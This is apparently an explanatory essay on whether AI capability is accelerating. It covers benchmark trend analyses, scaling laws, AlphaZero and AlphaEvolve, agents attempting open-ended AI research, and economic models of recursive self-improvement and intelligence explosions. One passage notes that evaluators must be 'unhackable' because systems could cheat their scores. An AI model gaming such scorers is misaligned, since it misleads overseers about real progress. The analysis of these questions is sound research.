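In April 2026 Epoch tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a definite date. More flexible curves usually fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions against the next six months of data, then moved forward by one data point and repeated the test.

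Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

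The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. In WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and companies have not trained them for these conditions. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

The three measures that show acceleration overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than three results out of four would suggest. All three lean on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on millions of attempts because a program can check the answers. The fourth measure, which shows no acceleration, also consists of code that a program scores. If that result is real, the speed-up depends on how many attempts and tools a model gets, even within programming.

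The timing of the break is more certain than the shape of the curves, because a smooth change of scale can straighten a gentle curve but can't remove a sudden change of slope. Something did change in 2024, but another straight line best fits what followed, which on a logarithmic scale means ordinary exponential growth at a higher rate. In older data, covering models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR similarly found that an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than a hyperbola.

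### Exponential inputs

Capability can grow exponentially without feedback if its inputs also grow exponentially. Epoch estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, cites a lower estimate of three- to fourfold.

The early scaling laws, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, describe what this computation buys. They concern the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When data and model size are not the bottleneck, the loss follows a power law:

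loss = constant × (computation)^(−0.05)

Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰, times as much computation, which is about a million times. If computation grows fivefold a year, that takes almost nine years, and the loss falls by about 8% a year. Later work by DeepMind was somewhat more favourable. It separated out a minimum loss that no model can get below and found that the rest shrinks faster than this formula implies.

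The 8% annual fall and the 3.6-fold annual growth in time horizons over the long run describe the same models. Both are possible because a slightly better text predictor can be much better at a long chain of steps, for the reasons in the previous section. The scaling law shows that a given improvement in prediction takes ever more computation, but not how useful that improvement is. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published its own record of perplexity, a quantity calculated from the loss, and proposed it as a way to monitor the pace of AI.

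Since 2024, horizons have grown much faster than the computation used for training. The main change was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After a model has learned from text, it attempts such problems many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting reasoning models also use more computation each time they answer. Epoch notes that these changes arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects can't be separated in the trend data.

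*METR Time Horizons* argues that this boost is temporary. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 unit out of a training budget of 100. Making it ten times larger raises the total to only 109. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 199, and a third raises it to 1,099. That third increase alone requires more than a year's growth in computation at the fivefold rate. A company can therefore scale up a new method quickly while the method uses little of the budget, but after that the method can grow only about as fast as the budget. The post forecast a return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027.

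The ECI showed no such slowdown by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 16 points higher, a rate of about 15 points a year.

A single company can also speed up while the field as a whole does not. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates, converted from Anthropic's figures, put the model roughly on the trend for the best models from all companies. Todd thinks Anthropic was probably catching up or had done an unusually large training run, but METR judged in a November 2026 assessment that AI-assisted research likely explained most of the company's acceleration.

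### Does the growth carry over to real work?

Naam compares the benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

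A 33-fold gap would not by itself contradict exponential growth. It is about five doublings, which would take less than two years at one every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the horizon at a success rate of about a quarter more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so some of this gain may not be real.

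These figures cover less than a year, which is too short to establish a growth curve of any shape, but they do make it risky to treat an index score as a measure of useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores.

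### Could a steady trend hide a singularity?

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024. The values for 2026 are too uncertain to show a further change because of the ceiling of the old task set. The ECI has risen roughly linearly since 2024, which is exponential growth only when measured in the odds of success or in task length. Possible evidence of a further acceleration comes from OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year for Epoch's version since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference could reflect a real acceleration or a different choice of benchmarks.

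A made-up example shows how little a year of data can settle. Suppose the index stood at 150 in August 2025 and was rising by 14 points a year, so that five points took a little over four months. On one path, every further five points take just as long, while on the other, each five points take 10% less time than the five before. The second path reaches a finite-time singularity, where the index becomes infinite, in early 2029.

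After 13 months, the steady path has gained about 15 points and the singular path about 17. The real index gained 16. By September 2027, the steady path would have gained 29 points and the singular path more than 40, a difference that would be easy to see in the ECI.

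## Does superhuman performance at a task make a system able to improve itself?

Test scores measure how well AI systems do the tasks in a test, however fast the scores rise. Runaway self-improvement would also require the systems to get better at making AI systems. Walsh thinks people who expect a singularity confuse these two abilities, and he considers this one of the strongest arguments against their view.

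### Walsh's argument and two replies

Chalmers wrote that if people produce a human-level AI by machine learning, they will probably be able to improve the learning algorithm soon afterwards. Walsh sees no reason to expect that. Suppose a system learns to prove mathematical identities. That skill doesn't help it improve the algorithm it learned with.

His main evidence is the deep-learning boom of the early 2010s. Programs became far better at recognizing speech and images, but this did nothing to improve deep learning itself, and people had to work out every improvement to the algorithms. He sees the same pattern in humans, who learn a particular task much more easily than they learn how to learn, and whose IQ scores rose only slowly over the past century.

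The comparison with humans is the weaker half of the argument, because people can't edit or copy their brains. Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), lists both abilities among the advantages a machine would have. As a reason for caution, he adds that people can read their own DNA and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. A system with access to its own code could be in the same position.

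Yampolskiy answers directly by repeating Good's argument that a superintelligent system is better than humans in every domain, including AI research. But this doesn't apply to Walsh's examples, since a speech recognizer is not better than people at everything. Yampolskiy calls this probably the strongest of Walsh's six objections.

A better reply is that, since 2016, AI systems have become good at some of the work of improving AI systems. Nobody needs a speech recognizer to design a neural network, but AI researchers spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, and current AI systems do both. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat human experts at a piece of AI research. In one, agents made the training of a small language model more efficient. In another, they found better ways to train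 a stronger model with the help of a weaker one. In all of these cases, though, the agents were trying to raise a fixed score that a program could calculate.

### AlphaZero: fast self-improvement inside a game

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, improved itself very quickly, but only in a limited sense. It was given only the rules and began by playing random moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains how it learned.

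AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move (*p*), and the other is a forecast of the result (*v*), from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program searches ahead through many possible continuations, mostly those that the network rates highly. The search produces a new set of move probabilities (*π*), which are usually better than the network's first guess because they take the consequences into account. The program plays both sides until the game ends with a result *z*. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

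(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p*

The first term of the training loss shrinks as the network's forecasts get closer to the real results. The second shrinks as its instant guesses get closer to what the search found. The loss also includes a small penalty on large parameters. The improved network then guides the search in later games, so the search finds better moves for the network to imitate.

DeepMind ran this loop for 700,000 training steps in each of three games. Stockfish and Elmo, the champion programs in chess and shogi (Japanese chess), were already stronger than the best humans. AlphaGo Lee, a version of DeepMind's earlier Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

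| Game | Program overtaken | Training time needed | Steps needed | Result of a 100-game match after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 300,000 | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 110,000 | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 165,000 | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero, a later version |

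The training times were short partly because DeepMind used so much hardware. It used 5,000 specialized chips just to generate the games, so the four hours of chess training amount to more than two years on a single chip.

AlphaZero's ratings rose steeply and then flattened. Some of the flattening in chess comes from the Elo scale, because very strong players mostly draw with each other, which compresses rating differences. If a draw counts as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish, a lead of only about 100 points, although it never lost. Skill at chess probably also has a real limit. Experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a perfect player could gain little against an opponent that rarely makes mistakes. Yampolskiy mentions checkers, which researchers have solved completely, leaving nothing to improve.

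In Go, the program was probably further from the limit of possible play. DeepMind had trained other versions of it for about 100 times as long, which would make little sense if a few hours were enough to reach that limit. Progress in Go more likely levelled off because the network's size was fixed and the run was limited in length.

AlphaZero could not have become better at designing learning algorithms, however long it ran. Its training changed only the network's parameters. People designed the training formula, the search procedure and the network's structure, and these stayed the same. The network could output only moves and forecasts of results, so it had no way to propose a better training formula. AlphaZero couldn't even use its chess skill in shogi, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

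### AlphaEvolve: small gains in its own training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May, produces programs, which can include parts of an AI system. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's process, which is modelled on natural selection. The system keeps a collection of candidate programs. A large language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the high-scoring versions are used in the next round.

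AlphaEvolve improved a routine used to train Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. According to Google DeepMind, the new version ran 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up a widely used routine called FlashAttention by up to 32.5%, and it cut the time for this kind of optimization from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. Google Cloud says a better way of scheduling jobs in data centres recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

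This is a kind of feedback that AlphaZero lacked, because a model helped to make its successors faster to train. But the gains are small, even on the company's own figures. If speeding up the routine by 23% saved only 1% of the training time, the routine must have taken up about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that 5%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls each year to a third of what it was. Matching one year of that progress would take about 110 successive savings of 1%.

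Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, producing "growth spurts". Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45%. Another tenfold improvement in the same process cuts the remaining total by only about 8%, because nearly all of it now comes from the other process. Some routines also have a natural limit, so one that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only double. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, unless AI also began to improve the parts limiting it.

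AlphaEvolve also depends on people to define what counts as an improvement. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which builds on the same approach, says that someone has to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand for each task, meaning a scoring program that the system can't cheat. This is feasible when the task is to make a routine give the same answer in less time, but much harder when it is to decide which line of research to pursue for the next six months.

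### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues separate two kinds of capability for this reason. Narrow capability is what helps find better AI algorithms, and broad capability is what makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability has to feed back into AI research, as with the self-amplifying ability Chalmers described, and this loop could accelerate even if broad capability did not.

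AI systems could become better and better at improving algorithms without their broad capability accelerating. Suppose they double algorithmic efficiency once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. If each doubling adds the same amount to broad capability, broad capability accelerates too. But suppose each doubling adds 4 points on some test of broad capability in the first year, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, perhaps because data on other kinds of work are scarce. The score then rises by 4 points every year.

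Cunningham and colleagues admit that such a clean division is a simplification. An acceleration would probably extend to other work that a program can check, including much of mathematics and software. They think acceleration limited to such areas is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while messier fields move slowly.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) goes further, arguing that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in most other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed thinks that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. They can practise coding because the internet is full of code, which is the work itself. For most other work, it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning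 from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. A better learning algorithm would need less data, but for many tasks no record of the work exists.

Reed argues that automated researchers who simulated the practice they need couldn't tell whether they were improving without a reliable way to judge the results. Even in software, he says, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular coding test. He also argues that some of the necessary information doesn't exist until people act. For example, even a very intelligent AI in a data centre couldn't work out how millions of customers will respond to a product they have never seen. Skill at running a company or winning an election would therefore have to come from slow and expensive work in the real world.

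The point about judging results seems right, and it applies to any field where an answer can look good but be wrong. The conclusion about speed is less certain. People often become competent through experience at jobs that have little written record. An AI system that learned as efficiently as people do would still need experience with real problems, but perhaps not very much, and its copies could share what they learned.

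Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. AlphaZero is a small counterexample, because DeepMind devised the method for Go and it then worked in chess and shogi with almost the same settings. But all three are board games with exact rules, so this is weak evidence about elections. Cunningham and colleagues also consider it possible that a narrow system, while working to raise benchmark scores, would discover a much more efficient way to learn, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress. Reed calls some of his own claims "bombastic" and says the one about missing data is partly a guess.

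Reed assumes that AI research can be automated. But AI research also includes work that no program can score, such as choosing a hypothesis or recognizing that a project has failed. If AI systems are poor at this work, the narrow loop will still need people to do it.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of work directly. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the new data differs from the old.

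For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper, with $3,000 to spend on the model, rented chips for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The only technical fault people had to fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and the reviewers recognized some of their own early ideas in them.

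Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, when their first experiments failed. They based this decision on small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches to the alarm within 14 hours. It still had 110 hours before the original deadline, but instead of looking for a seventh approach, it argued that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to this conclusion "a huge leap".

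On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on traits received a 2 and the paper on the alarm a 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers objected to the choice of data, to conclusions that the evidence didn't support, and to dense writing that made it hard to tell what the agents had done. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. The agents had used less than half of their budget for the model, although they could check the budget at any time. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make their papers look better.

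A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then worked on the alarm question using OpenAI's own agent software. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by using real data that had changed over time, but its experiments were again too small to settle the question, and it contributed nothing new. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

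Two questions are too few to establish how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers were co-authors of the study who had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some leading members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, a bias that the paper discloses. The study also had no human comparison. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and a good researcher with only six days might also have written a paper that deserved rejection. But lack of time doesn't explain why an agent with 110 hours left stopped looking for new approaches.

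The results also depend on which models were tested. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, and developers have released stronger models since. It is also unclear how much these failures would slow an AI company down. Much of its progress may come from raising well-defined scores, which agents already do well, while people choose the questions. How much this arrangement speeds companies up is a separate question from whether agents can do research alone.

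Mathematics is a useful comparison because a program can often check a proposed solution. AlphaEvolve has produced many record results, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use it for mathematical discovery. It could search through far more candidates than the experts could, but even in mathematics they spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions.

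Open-ended research might become more like mathematics if AI systems could judge it reliably, because companies could then train models on those judgements, as they already do with test results for code. In the study, AI reviewers available to the agents pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. The reviewer was right to reject the drafts, but neither agent wrote a good paper, so the rejections don't show whether it can tell good papers from bad ones.

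## What kind of feedback would produce runaway growth?

AI systems that could do every part of AI research would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that the feedback could still fade if each new idea is harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on the strength of the feedback, which most recent models describe with a single number.

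### Three strengths of feedback

Let *A* stand for AI capability, measured on some scale. The usual starting point is this equation:

increase in *A* per year = *k* × *A*ᵖ

Here *k* sets the overall pace, and *p* is the feedback exponent. Doubling *A* multiplies the yearly increase by 2ᵖ. If *p* is 0, there is no feedback, and *A* grows by the same amount each year. If *p* is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so the percentage growth rate stays the same.

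If *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year, then after *t* years *A* is (1 + *t*/2)² for an exponent of 0.5, e^*t* for an exponent of 1, and 1/(1 − *t*/2)² for an exponent of 1.5.

| Time | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
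| 2 years | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |

With an exponent of 0.5, feedback makes the yearly increase in *A* keep growing, but more slowly than *A* itself. The percentage growth rate therefore falls from 100% a year at the start to 50% after two years, and *A* takes 18 years to reach 100. With an exponent of 1.5, *A* passes every finite level before the end of the second year.

In this equation, any exponent *p* above 1 leads to a finite-time singularity, but it can be a long way off. Starting from *A* = 1, the singularity occurs after 1/(*k*(*p* − 1)) years. With *k* = 1, that is 2 years for an exponent of 1.5, 10 years for 1.1 and 100 years for 1.01.

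Human population growth is one historical example of an exponent well above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years, the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.

### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent depends on the scale used to measure capability. For the chess program that gained 50 Elo points every year, the exponent is 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the scale of playing strength. Modellers therefore often let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

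The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of research in 1995:

increase in *A* per year = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is how productive each of them is. The number *λ*, which is at most 1, describes crowding. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 52%, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The number *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, once *A* has quadrupled, the same number of researchers achieves only half the percentage growth it did at first.

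With a fixed number of human researchers, the feedback exponent is 1 − *β*, or 0.5 in this example, and progress is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

AI could change this, because progress would then supply the researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and that workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. If AI does all the research, *L* equals the available computing power multiplied by *A*. With computing power fixed, Jones's equation becomes:

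increase in *A* per year = constant × *A*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*) = constant × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

The feedback exponent is now 1 + *λ* − *β*. It is above 1 exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*, which means *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and *r* is 1.2.

This answers the common objection that an intelligence explosion would require research to have no diminishing returns. In the example, researchers get in each other's way and ideas get harder to find, but the workforce grows fast enough to make up for both.

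The number *r* is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The next doubling of effort takes twice as much work, but there are now 2.3 times as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes less time. If *r* is 0.8, there are only 1.7 times as many, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

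However, *r* doesn't determine how quickly growth speeds up. With an exponent of 1.1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take seven and a half years, and the singularity comes after about 15. If *λ* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.25, *r* is still 1.2, but the exponent is only 1.05, and the singularity comes after about 29 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines *r* differently, using it for the exponent.

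Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) builds on a model of this kind. It defines a software intelligence explosion as accelerating progress that comes from better software alone, on the chips developers already have, so it would not have to wait for new chip factories.

The equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the equation as a rough lower bound, since developers could also use some of that labour to make the systems more intelligent.

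Tadepalli (2026) raises a more serious problem in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The equation implies that enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. According to the equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the previous section's experiments suggest he is right, since a thousand copies of an agent that gives up on a question after 14 hours won't necessarily answer it.

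### When AI does only part of the work

The exponent 1 + *λ* − *β* assumes that people do none of the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, which also covers teams of people and AI systems. They describe each link in the feedback as an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. Growth in algorithmic efficiency then accelerates by itself if

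strength of the self-loop + strength of the core loop > 1

The self-loop is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In Jones's model, its strength is 1 − *β*. The core loop goes from efficiency to capability and from capability back to research, so its strength is the product of the elasticities of those two steps. If the two loops' strengths add up to less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If they add up to exactly 1, growth is exponential.

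In the example in which AI does all the research, the self-loop has a strength of 0.5 and the core loop 0.6, for a total of 1.1, the same as the exponent. If a 1% gain in efficiency instead made the systems only 0.5% more capable at research, the core loop would have a strength of 0.3, the total would be 0.8, and progress would fizzle out.

Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition as a product of three factors: the return to research (*r*), how strongly total research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to efficiency. While people still do much of the work, a 1% gain in capability might add only 0.4% to total research effort. If *r* is 1.2 and the third factor is 1, the product is 0.48, far below the threshold.

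So *r* can be above 1 today without runaway growth, and in a rough calibration from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put current feedback below the threshold. But the second factor should rise as AI takes over more of the research, so the feedback could cross the threshold even if *r* stays the same and humans still do some of the research.

Economic feedback loops can also contribute. More capable systems bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next systems more capable. The version of the condition that includes these loops adds their strengths to that of the core loop. If the core loop contributes 0.7 and two economic loops contribute 0.2 each, the total is 1.1, and growth accelerates even though no single loop would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop.

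Tadepalli splits the feedback differently, to avoid treating many students as equivalent to one Radford. In his model, research consists of many tasks that can only partly replace one another. Progress has to raise both the share of tasks AI can do (capability) and the amount of work each chip does on those tasks (efficiency).

Acceleration can sustain itself only if the returns to research on efficiency and on capability are both above 1. A very high return on one can't make up for a low return on the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress, however efficiently it does the others. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

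In the simplest case, the efficiency return is again *λ*/*β*. The capability return depends on how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do falls. With *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.5 and Tadepalli's value for how easily one task can replace another, research could accelerate without end in this model only if that share falls by at least a fifth each time efficiency doubles. The share never has to reach zero, so this could happen even if people always have some tasks left to do.

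A third version of the threshold borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI:

reproduction number = share that gets through × gain / hardening

The gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research. Only a share of it reaches the next system, because some is lost when, for example, AI-written code fails its tests or waits for a person to review it. Hardening is the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult. If the gain left after accounting for these losses and hardening is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one system to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade.

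In the example with *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, the gain is 0.6 and the hardening is 0.5. The reproduction number is 1.2, the same as *r*, if everything gets through, but 0.96 if only 80% does. A company could therefore drop below the threshold of 1 just by checking AI-written work more slowly.

Burtsev shows that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for the number to be above 1. A company that doubles its budget may progress much faster without changing how much each improvement contributes to the next. A company whose number has just passed 1 may still progress at an ordinary pace for some time.

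Several companies can also be above the threshold together even if each is below it alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 within that company and adds 0.4 at its rival, which reads its papers or uses its models. The combined number is 1.1, so even a perfect measurement inside one company could miss a runaway.

The reproduction number can also fall back below 1. In Burtsev's reference case, hardening doubles by the time a line of research is halfway to its limit and quintuples by four-fifths of the way. A reproduction number that starts at 2.5 therefore falls to 1.25 at the halfway point and to 0.5 at four-fifths, unless a new approach opens up more room or increases the gain.

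### Improvement comes in rounds

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In practice, someone has to train, test and deploy a better system before it can help build the next one. Forethought acknowledges this simplification, and Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it matters a great deal for whether a singularity can happen.

With an exponent of 1.5, capability reached a singularity after two years. Suppose instead that improvements arrive only every six months, and each round adds half a year's growth at the rate set by the system that existed when the round began. Capability is then 2.4 after one year, 8.8 after two, 72 after three and about 4,100 after four. Growth is still faster than exponential, since *A* grows 3.6-fold in the second year and 56-fold in the fourth. But *A* never becomes infinite, because any finite period contains a finite number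 of rounds, and each round adds a finite amount.

This is true of any loop whose rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, however large the improvements are. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. His theorem gives two conditions for a singularity, and both must hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
2. The improvements add up without limit.

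Generation times of 1 year, ½, ¼ and so on add up to two years, which meets the first condition. Generation times of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not meet it, because their total grows without limit, although very slowly. The second condition is much easier to meet, since adding the same small amount in every round is enough.

Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme loops. In one, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, but there is no singularity. The other has a singularity, even though its *n*th round is barely shorter, at 1/*n*^1.01 years, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*.

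The first loop can be more dangerous than the second, even though only the second reaches a singularity. If both start at *A* = 1, the first grows to a number with more than 600 digits in just over two years. By then the second has reached about 3, and its singularity is about a century away. The theorem correctly identifies which loop becomes infinite, but that is of little use for predicting the first few years.

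Doubling times can also mislead, because they can approach zero without a singularity. This happens to the doubling time of *A* in the example with six-month rounds, where the generation time stays at six months.

Even in a continuous model, growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity. Suppose each AI researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers, *A*. The yearly increase in *A* is then proportional to *A* × log *A*. The logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, but *A* stays finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. Such growth is a narrow special case in continuous models, but Ord considers it the default in models with rounds.

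Burtsev's model, which includes a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research, leads to a similar limit. However many people and chips a company adds, the effects of an improvement can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2, they grow by at most 20% a year if a cycle takes one year, and can slightly more than double in a year if it takes three months. Past a certain point, growth speeds up only if the cycle gets shorter or the feedback gets stronger.

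### Solomonoff's doublings, with a floor

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a model in which the generation time does shrink to zero. It uses the same arithmetic as the illustration that Chalmers took from Yudkowsky, in which ever faster AI systems fit infinitely many doublings of computing speed into four years.

Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need at least that long to produce a new generation of chips.

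| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Year completed, no floor | Year completed, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3rd | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4th | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5th | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6th | 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |

The two versions are identical for three years and nine months. After that, speed in the version with the floor doubles every three months. This is ordinary exponential growth, at 16-fold a year compared with about 1.4-fold at the original pace. At year 4, speed reaches 32 in this version and becomes infinite in the other.

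If each round takes some minimum amount of time, growth isn't always exponential. If each round added a fixed amount of speed instead of doubling it, growth would eventually become linear. If each round multiplied the speed by more than the last one did, growth would remain faster than exponential, but without a singularity.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and a minimum would make a practical difference unless it were very short. Replacing the current technology for printing chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. AI systems can take just seconds to rewrite the software around a model, but Ord expects such quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same.

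Forethought argues that developers could use part of each gain in algorithmic efficiency to shorten the next training run, since more efficient algorithms can reach the same capability with less computation. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much shorter the rounds would need to get. An endless series of rounds takes a finite total time if the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times as fast, and so on, but not if they are only two and three times as fast. A true singularity would require training time to keep shrinking forever, and Forethought doesn't claim that it could.

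Ord puts the pieces together as a sequence of four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of it. Generation times fall, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
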